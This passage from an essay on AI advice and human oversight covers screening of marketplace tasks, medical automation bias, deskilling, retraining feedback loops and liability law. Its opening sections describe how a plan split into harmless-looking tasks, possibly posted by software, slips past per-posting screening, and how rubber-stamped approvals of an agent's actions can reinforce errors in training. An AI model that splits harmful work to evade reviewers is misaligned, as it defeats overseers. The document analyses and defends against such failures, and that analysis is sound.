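This result probably makes screening look better than it would be in practice. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same postings, and they acknowledge that a careful poster could evade them. The six types of abuse they describe add up to only 35 postings, so it is unclear what was wrong with the rest. The rules would still be worth having, since the marketplace appeared to have no screening at the time and some of the abuse was blatant. But the rules examine one posting at a time, so they would miss a plan whose parts all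 look harmless.

### How people can see the whole

A short statement of purpose lets each person check whether their task fits it. *Processes and determinants of integration of eGFR in physicians' drug prescriptions* describes a pharmacist who phoned a doctor because an antibiotic dose looked too low. The doctor had correctly reduced it for the patient's weak kidneys, but the prescription did not give the reason. Including the kidney result on prescriptions avoids such calls and lets the pharmacist notice when a dose is wrong for the patient. On the marketplace, Pérez Colomé found a task that paid someone €9 to walk in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. The task was probably harmless, but it came with no explanation, so the worker had no way to judge.

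A malicious user can state a false purpose, but that creates a record that investigators can compare with the other tasks, and a worker may notice that the task doesn't fit the stated purpose.

Somebody also needs to see the full plan. If five people each have an independent 5% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 23%. Adding a reviewer who sees all of it and independently has a 60% chance of objecting raises this to 69%. The reviewer should not be the user who wants the plan carried out, since that user may be the source of the harm. Thompson recommends appointing overseers who know the organisation well and are independent of its pressures, but warns that these requirements conflict. People often learn how an organisation works by becoming close to those inside it, which can make them less independent.

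Giving everyone the same information doesn't replace that person's judgement. *Effect of an Electronic Medication Reconciliation Intervention on Adverse Drug Events* reports a trial of software that compared patients' hospital drugs with those they took at home. The software greatly reduced unintended differences between the two lists, but had no significant effect on harm from drugs within 30 days. Two lists can match and still contain three drugs that a patient shouldn't take together.

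People who see only part of a plan need a right to ask about the rest, and someone who can answer. The nurse in the case of the missing paperwork asked, but the doctor knew no more than the nurse did. A worker hired by software should be able to reach an accountable human, because an answer from the software alone would be little protection if the software's aim is the problem. The worker should also be able to pause the task without losing pay or getting a bad rating.

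Finally, people need somewhere to report doubts that are too weak to justify a refusal. Suppose five people each have a 30% chance of finding something slightly odd about a harmful plan, and two reports trigger a review. If the reports are independent, a review follows 47% of the time. That is about twice as often as the same people would stop the plan if each had a 5% chance of objecting and one objection were enough. If each has a 5% chance of finding something odd in a harmless plan, only about 2% of harmless plans trigger a review.

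Pooling reports works only if whoever receives them can tell that the tasks belong together. A hospital can link tasks through the patient's record. On the marketplace, Mehta and Deshkumar found one account that had posted 20 tasks under three different names. The site could link those tasks through the account, but to link tasks from several accounts, it would need to know which person or company was behind each account.

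## What people learn from outcomes, and the skills they lose

Someone who runs a single errand for an online marketplace may never find out what it was for. But a doctor or official who gets advice from the same system every day can see how their decisions turn out and adjust how much they trust the system. If this adjustment worked well, both over-reliance and under-reliance would shrink with experience.

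People often find it hard to learn from outcomes. Some outcomes come late, as when a doctor follows a program's advice and misses a cancer that another hospital finds two years later. Outcomes are also unreliable evidence, since some patients recover after bad treatment and others die after good treatment.

Small numbers of cases mislead people even when they learn promptly and for certain whether each piece of advice was right. An adviser that is right 90% of the time makes an average of two mistakes in 20 cases. An adviser that is right 80% of the time makes two or fewer mistakes in about one in five sets of 20 cases, so a doctor could easily mistake the 80% adviser for the better one.

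People also see only the result of the action they took. A doctor who gives a drug on a program's advice doesn't find out how the patient would have done without the drug.

### Physicians who had the evidence in front of them

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn from immediate outcomes. They recruited physicians through an online survey platform and asked them to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. The results cover the 223 physicians who remained after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients. Labels that supposedly came from an AI system marked half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

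The labels were wrong because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
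| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look right, much as a forecast that a bank will fail can push it towards failure. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the first group got the drug. A physician could discover the mistake only by comparing the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

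Even that comparison was weak evidence for any one physician, who treated an average of 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, chance alone would typically put the two recovery rates about ten percentage points apart. A physician who assumed somebody had tested the AI could reasonably keep believing in a modest difference. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, since the disease was unfamiliar and the physicians knew nothing about how the system worked.

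The physicians' ratings are harder to excuse in the second experiment. The average physician left about 25 patients untreated, and about 18 of them would have recovered without the drug. If the drug had been as effective as the ratings suggest, only four or five would have. Some physicians may have answered a different question by reporting the share of *treated* patients who recovered, which was 70% in both experiments and close to their ratings for the "high sensitivity" group. This could explain why they rated a useless drug so highly, but it doesn't explain the 20-point gap between the two labels.

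Real practice differs from this task in ways that could help or hurt. The physicians had no patient histories and no colleagues to consult, but they got 60 clear, immediate results in one sitting with no patients lost to follow-up, which rarely happens in practice. The study also relied on participants' own reports that they were physicians.

The result may also have little to do with AI. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern among members of the public, even though it didn't present the labels as an AI's. In the first experiment with physicians, those who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more often, so a hospital probably couldn't identify the people at risk by asking who trusts the software.

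### Seeing results only after acting

A doctor who carefully counts outcomes can still draw the wrong conclusions if their decisions determine which outcomes they see. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models someone who supervises a machine that recommends for or against an action, such as a biopsy. The biopsy shows whether the machine was right, so if nobody does one, the supervisor learns nothing from that patient.

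Suppose a good program correctly judges whether a patient has cancer 90% of the time, both for patients who have it and for those who don't. A poor program is right 80% of the time, and the doctor alone 85%. The doctor doesn't know which program the hospital bought. The good program is slightly more likely to give a right answer (90% against 80%), but the poor one is twice as likely to give a wrong answer (20% against 10%). After one wrong answer, the doctor therefore needs to see about six right ones to be as confident as before that the hospital bought the good program.

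In fact, the hospital has the good program. The table shows what the doctor sees per 1,000 patients, assuming the doctor and the program make mistakes independently.

| Who decides on biopsies | Right answers the doctor sees | Wrong answers the doctor sees | Trust in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program, because the doctor follows it | 90 | 90 | Falls |
| The doctor, who overrides the program | 198 | 22 | Rises |

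A doctor who follows the program does 180 biopsies, and half of them find no cancer. The program was also right about 810 healthy patients, but they had no biopsy, so those successes don't affect the doctor's opinion of it. The doctor comes to trust the program less, starts to override it, and now does 220 biopsies. Of these, 135 find no cancer, and the program had advised against most of those 135. Its record looks excellent again, so the doctor goes back to following it. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that under conditions like these the doctor's opinion of the program never settles.

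ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* explains that a person who doesn't distrust machines can still override a good program year after year because of what they get to see. A hospital that watched this doctor do so might mistake the behavior for algorithm aversion.

When most patients have the disease, a doctor can make the opposite mistake. If 700 of 1,000 have it, a doctor who follows the *poor* program sees 560 right answers and 60 wrong ones. That is more than nine to one, so the doctor may become convinced that the program is the good one. The program also misses 140 patients with the disease, but the doctor doesn't see these errors because none of those patients are tested.

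The doctor in the model reasons correctly about the biopsies but ignores everyone who didn't have one. Half of the biopsies recommended by the good program find cancer, compared with 31% for the poor one, so a doctor who knew what to expect would find 90 false alarms reassuring. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove in an appendix that someone who also takes proper account of the unverified cases does learn which program they have. Missed cancers also often surface eventually. The model is therefore most worrying for a person who learns from their own memorable cases, and less so for a hospital that records all the advice and follows up the patients who didn't have a biopsy.

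### Practice that people stop getting

Working through a case also keeps a person able to judge the next one. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that an assistant that is always right may teach people less than one known to err, because people sensibly stop checking it. According to the theory, a genuine check teaches the same thing whatever prompted it, and reading explanations without checking them does not make up for missed checks. The theory still needs testing on people, but it fits the case of a nurse who accepts 98% of a program's insulin doses and so gets as much practice as ever at giving insulin but much less at working out the dose.

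The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. Designers automate the routine work and leave operators to take over when something unusual happens. But the routine work was how operators kept up their skills and their sense of what the process was doing. As the automation improves, operators get less practice and the cases left to them get harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents.

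The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The tool switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

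The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

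This before-and-after comparison included no centres without AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed to the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the groups may have differed in ways the analysis couldn't adjust for. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas and cancers as before. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

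If the drop is real, it also complicates trials of the tool itself. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI arrives, and afterwards find them in 28% with AI and 22% without it. A trial that alternated between working with and without AI would show a six-point gain, although patients were no better off than before AI arrived. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori raise this possibility in their reply to letters about the study, but describe their work as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

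In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors were reallocating their skill rather than losing it. If AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. That may be worthwhile when the AI is on, but it doesn't help patients examined without it.

### A trial that found no lasting loss

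In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
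|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, the inexperienced doctors did significantly better with the AI, but returned to about their starting level once it was removed. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

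The trial is good evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would miss a decline in doctors' ability to spot those. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors, so they may have mostly ignored it, in which case they had little reason to lose their skills.

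The two studies also differed in timing, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps, a habit that might well reverse. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons.

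Even a temporary loss of skill matters for an intermediary, because the system's serious mistakes come while people are used to relying on it, which is closer to the situation in the Polish study. Hospitals don't usually withdraw a system and give their staff months to recover before it makes such a mistake.

### When the system learns from the people it advised

Developers often retrain a system on recent records. If the system influenced decisions in those records, its old mistakes can become part of the evidence it is trained on.

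Suppose doctors who work alone recognise a dangerous kind of rash in 60 of 100 patients. A hospital then introduces a program that wrongly classes this rash as harmless, and the doctors, swayed by the advice, now recognise it in only 30 of 100. If the hospital retrains the program on the doctors' final diagnoses, 70% of the new records contain the program's own mistake, and a program that learns the most common diagnosis will repeat it. It would have learned the right answer from the records made before it was introduced. Collecting more of the new records only makes it more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

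An audit based on the same records would also overstate the program's accuracy. Judged against the final diagnoses, the program would appear correct for 70 of these 100 patients, when it was correct for none of them.

Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar loop in language models, which developers commonly train on human feedback. A tired supervisor who approves an agent's action without reading it leaves the same record as one who checked it carefully. If developers treat both approvals as signs of good work, training can reinforce whatever the tired supervisor missed. Their position paper presents this loop as a possibility they have not measured.

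Training on outcomes instead of decisions avoids some of this, but outcomes also depend on the advice. In the first experiment with the fictitious drug, "low sensitivity" patients would recover less often because physicians treated fewer of them. A model retrained on recoveries alone would predict fewer recoveries for these patients, as if the labels had been right. Recording who got the drug would fix that, as long as physicians treated enough patients in both groups. Good advice can distort the records too. If nurses respond to warnings and prevent low blood sugar, a retrained model may rate such patients as safe.

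A hospital can limit the damage by storing the advice with each decision, so that developers know which records it may have influenced. It can also ask doctors to diagnose a sample of patients before seeing any advice, and retrain the program on those diagnoses. This retraining works only while the doctors can still diagnose well on their own.

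## Who the law says decided, and who gets blamed

In law, a doctor who is out of practice at diagnosing without software is usually still the person who made the diagnosis. But lawmakers and courts draw the line between advice and decision in different places, so a system that only advises under one law can be the decision-maker under another. Where the line falls affects which rules the developer has to meet and whom an injured person can sue. Juries may blame someone other than whoever the law treats as the decision-maker.

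### Software that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that support clinical decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the exemption. According to the law firm Covington, an exempt program can't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions. It must also be intended to let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

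The legal test that separates advice from decision is whether the developer intends the software to let doctors review its recommendations independently. A program that displays its reasoning and sources could pass even if no doctor ever read them. Doctors who do check can also miss mistakes, as physicians did in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, even though they could compare every recommendation with the written case.

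In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance. Under the 2022 version, an exempt program had to offer a list of options, even when only one made clinical sense. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, such as a particular approved drug for the doctor to consider, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Covington points out that the FDA has not changed its reading of the statute or explained how a developer should judge when only one option is appropriate.

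Doctors probably lose little if the options that disappear were included only to satisfy a regulator. Real alternatives are more useful, as they were to the player in Deception Chess.

The FDA still treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, but its stated reason is now that a professional in a hurry may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation independently. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, cites the FDA's example of advice that needs a response within 24 hours. On that reading, a sepsis alert or a recommendation for an insulin dose due within the hour would not qualify for the exemption, however well the software explained its basis.

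The agency moved its discussion of automation bias to the same condition. Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern with only one article, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute, before smartphones were widespread. That criticism of the citation is fair, but the trial of planted errors and the mammogram experiment now support the concern much better. Neither study shows that 24 hours is the right cut-off.

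### A credit score that was already a decision

European data-protection law puts more weight on what people do with the output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that a contract with the person requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Someone who faces an automated decision under the contract or consent exception can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

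Under guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". The employee's involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and the employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In the SCHUFA case, the person who supposedly made the decision worked for a different company from the one that produced the score. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. A lender received a poor score for an applicant and refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions.

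The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability, and SCHUFA's calculation was entirely automatic. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score had a significant effect on the applicant. The Court of Justice concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

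The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If the law treated only the lender as having made a decision, the applicant could have asked the lender for an explanation that the lender didn't have, while SCHUFA, which had the explanation, would not have had to give it to anyone.

So an adviser can be answerable for a decision when the intermediary does little more than pass it on. Awkwardly, this makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score could be advice at a bank that weighs it against payslips and a decision at one that refuses everyone below a cut-off. The court set no percentage for how often a lender must follow the score before it counts as a decision. Disagreement as rare as the Polish job centres' would suggest strong reliance, but a lender who investigated every case and usually reached the same conclusion as the score would also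 rarely disagree.

### The AI Act's rules for the person in charge

Under the EU's AI Act, software used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing normally counts as high-risk. A program can be exempt if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision, for example because it only does preparatory work. This exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals.

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

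Awareness is probably the weakest of these protections, since wrong advice still affected the trained physicians in Qazi's trial. Whether an overseer has authority is easier to check. Spanish police officers can raise a VioGén risk level but not lower it, and the AI Act's high-risk list includes software that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. If VioGén counts as AI, which is unclear because it is a checklist with fixed weights, Spain may have trouble reconciling the ban on lowering risk levels with the overseer's power under the Act to reverse the output.

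Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much the second person adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly accepts 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both accept only 4%. But the software picks out faces because they look alike, so some false matches will be near-doubles that could fool almost anyone. Suppose near-doubles make up a fifth of false matches, and each person accepts 80% of them and 5% of the rest. Each still accepts 20% overall, but both accept about 13%.

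EU or national law can waive the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

These oversight rules do not apply yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. Amendments that the EU institutions agreed in 2026 delayed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018.

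### What an injured patient has to prove

None of these tests determines who pays when advice leads to harm. A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor fell below the *standard of care* and that this caused the injury. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* describes similar requirements in Romanian practice, where the patient has to show harm, a causal link and fault.

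A doctor is therefore not automatically negligent for following wrong advice or overriding right advice. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that this gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who gives standard treatment is fairly safe in court even if the AI had correctly recommended something better. But the standard can change. Once most radiologists use a program to look for bleeds, a radiologist who works without one may fall below the standard.

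Jurors may be more accepting of nonstandard treatment than that argument assumes. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to give nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think.

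A patient who sues the software's developer in the United States may face the *learned intermediary doctrine*, which courts developed for prescription drugs. A manufacturer normally has to warn the people who use its product, but the manufacturer of a prescription drug can meet this duty by warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. If the manufacturer warned doctors that a drug can damage the kidneys and a doctor prescribed it carelessly, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

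A developer could argue that the doctrine also applies to its clinical AI system. The argument would be reasonable if the developer had told hospitals that its model often misses small bleeds in older patients, but weak if it had told them only that the model is wrong 5% of the time. A doctor can check whether a patient has kidney disease before prescribing a risky drug, but can't tell from an overall error rate which recommendations to distrust. The doctrine also covers only warnings, so it is no defence to a claim that the product's design was defective. Some courts make exceptions where no doctor weighs the risks for each patient, as in mass vaccination.

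Developers can also use contracts to assign the final decision to doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020) likewise described courts as reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable.

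Under the FDA's exemption, a developer who enables doctors to review each recommendation can avoid device regulation, and can then point to the same feature in court as evidence that the doctor made the decision.

The law may be moving the other way. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't negligent. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients will still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, although judges can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

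### What mock jurors made of an AI's warning

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and those that don't can take years, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the best-known experiment in NEJM AI in 2025. Of the 1,334 participants, about half read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage. The rest read about a missed lung cancer that proved fatal. Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

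The radiologist missed the abnormality in every version of the scenario. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI system had also examined the scan, what the AI found, and whether participants learned its error rate. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results for each group.

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
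|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI found the bleed, participants sided with the patient 16.6 percentage points more often than when there was no AI. With about 130 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 28 points, so the penalty for contradicting a correct AI is probably real, but its size is uncertain. When the AI also missed the abnormality, it made no significant difference unless participants learned its error rate.

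Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives Bernstein's explanation that people tend to think AI gets everything right. That would account for why participants were more lenient towards radiologists once they heard about false alarms. A simpler possibility is that ignoring a correct flag looks bad because the flag shows that someone could have found the bleed and gave the radiologist a second chance to find it. Ignoring a colleague's correct warning might look just as bad, but the study didn't test this, since no group read about a human colleague.

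Hindsight also makes jurors harsh towards radiologists who used no AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who pointed out that once a lawyer has shown jurors an abnormality, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. Convincing them would presumably be even harder if an AI had marked the abnormality on the scan.

A 50% false-alarm rate means that half of the AI's flags are real, so a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed before the radiologist looks at it. That is a very good reason to look carefully. Yet participants who learned the false-alarm rate sided with the patient less often in the brain-bleed case, 48.8% of the time instead of 72.9%. They may have concluded only that the AI was unreliable. In the cancer case, the drop was under six points, which chance could easily produce.

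Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up experiment in which 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% of participants found against the radiologist when the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and 53% did when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

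The second radiologist got more sympathy despite missing the same bleed twice. That is consistent with malpractice law, which concerns how carefully a doctor worked, not just whether the diagnosis was right. But the experiment doesn't show that reading twice catches more bleeds. A hospital could adopt the routine just to protect itself legally, and a hurried second look would leave the same record as a thorough one.

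All these participants read short written accounts and answered alone. Real jurors hear both sides' expert witnesses, get instructions from a judge and argue with one another, which could make the effect of the AI's flag larger or smaller. The comparisons between groups are also more informative than the raw percentages. The 73% figure is not an estimate of how many such lawsuits would succeed.

### Why a cautious doctor follows the flag

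Suppose a radiologist sees nothing on a scan that the AI has flagged. Let $p$ be the probability that the abnormality is real anyway, $M$ the penalty the radiologist expects for dismissing a correct flag, and $F$ the penalty for following a false one. A radiologist who wants only to minimise the expected penalty dismisses the flag if

$$p < \frac{F}{M+F}$$

When a radiologist follows a false flag, the patient usually gets another scan, and few patients sue over that. If $M$ is 100 times $F$, the radiologist dismisses a flag only when the chance of a real abnormality is below about 1%.

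The mock-jury result makes $M$ larger. The ratio of 72.9% to 56.3% is about 1.3, so if $M$ rises from 100 to 130 times $F$, the cut-off falls from about 1% to just under 0.8%, a fairly small change. Most of the pressure to order another scan comes from an older imbalance in which missed bleeds lead to lawsuits and unnecessary scans rarely do.

AI may add more pressure by creating a record. A radiologist who sees nothing unusual on 1,000 scans writes 1,000 normal reports. If an AI flags 50 of those scans, the radiologist has to contradict it or order a test each time, and a lawyer may later find every contradiction in the file.

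Whether this hurts patients depends on how bad a missed abnormality is for them compared with an unnecessary scan. If it is 50 times as bad, a radiologist who cared only about the patient would dismiss flags with a probability below about 2%. One who dismisses them only below 0.8% therefore orders some scans that, on average, do more harm than good. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports Bernstein's concern about such "defensive medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious. But if a missed abnormality is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the right cut-off is about 0.5%, and even the frightened radiologist, who uses 0.8%, orders too few scans.

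More pressure to follow AI advice could also do some good where clinicians ignore sound recommendations, as they often did in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult.

An AI that finds nothing creates the opposite problem. In the brain-bleed case, participants who heard that the AI had also missed the bleed, and that only 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal, sided with the patient 34% of the time. A radiologist who expects that much leniency has less reason to search hard when the AI finds nothing.

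The incentive to follow is also much weaker for advice about treatment. Following a false flag leads to an extra scan, but following a wrong dose can kill the patient, so $F$ may be as large as $M$. *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it*, from the American Medical Association, advises physicians that relying on AI whose developer is not transparent about it will probably increase their risk of liability.

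Mock-jury studies cannot show that fear of lawsuits changes what radiologists do. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) used a more direct test in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, varying whether anyone could later see what the AI found. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, and three of those times they saw results from a sham AI that was wrong about 12 X-rays. In one condition, the researchers told them that the AI's results would not be saved. With only six readers, this pilot study could not establish how much a permanent record matters.

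### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Mock jurors often blamed the radiologist, but some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias described this *responsibility gap* in 2004. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and have some control over it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse. But a machine that learns from experience can follow rules that no programmer wrote and no operator can predict. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for what they do, and that society must either stop using them or accept that nobody will be responsible for some harms.

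An advisory system does nothing until a person acts on its advice, so there is no responsibility gap if that person understood the advice and could have refused it. But if a doctor had no way to tell that the advice was wrong, the doctor doesn't meet Matthias's condition for responsibility, and neither does the developer. Hospitals can name someone as responsible for each decision without giving that person any more knowledge or control.

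Matthias's conclusion is also too strong. A developer may not be able to predict which bleed a model will miss, but can know that it will miss some, measure how many and tell hospitals. That supports blaming the developer for careless testing, though perhaps not for every error that remains after careful testing.

In practice, people usually find someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that blame often falls on the nearest person, even one who had little control over the system. She called this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. This differs from the problem of many hands, in which blame is spread over so many people that it may reach nobody.

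One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. They made serious mistakes, but the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

The controller at Überlingen was in a similar position. The BFU found that his employer, Skyguide, had long tolerated leaving one controller on duty at night. In 2004 a man whose wife and two children died in the collision killed him. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four other Skyguide employees of negligent homicide, long after the public had blamed the controller.

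Someone can be at fault and still take blame that belongs to others. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, though federal investigators also criticised the company's weak supervision of its drivers. The driver's distraction was a failing, but it was also a predictable result of asking someone to watch a car that rarely needed help.

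Some evidence suggests that medicine has the same tendency. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They argued that responsibility shifts unduly to the human operator because people see the operator as in control. Whether the shift is undue in a particular case depends on how much control the doctor had. A radiologist whose hospital requires the software and allows a minute per scan has much less control than one with time to look again at a flagged scan, but a jury that hears only that the doctor had the final say may not learn about those working conditions.

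### Whether the law should protect doctors

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organisation in the United States, called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products they used as intended injure patients. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants claims to go instead to manufacturers and vendors, and to hospitals or insurers that require the use of a product that causes harm. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

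The AMA had published a more general principle in October. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) quotes it as dividing accountability by "each party's authority, access to information, and ability to prevent or mitigate harm". Developers would answer for what they build, health systems for how they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can meaningfully exercise. Bruce's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that make one party cover another's legal costs.

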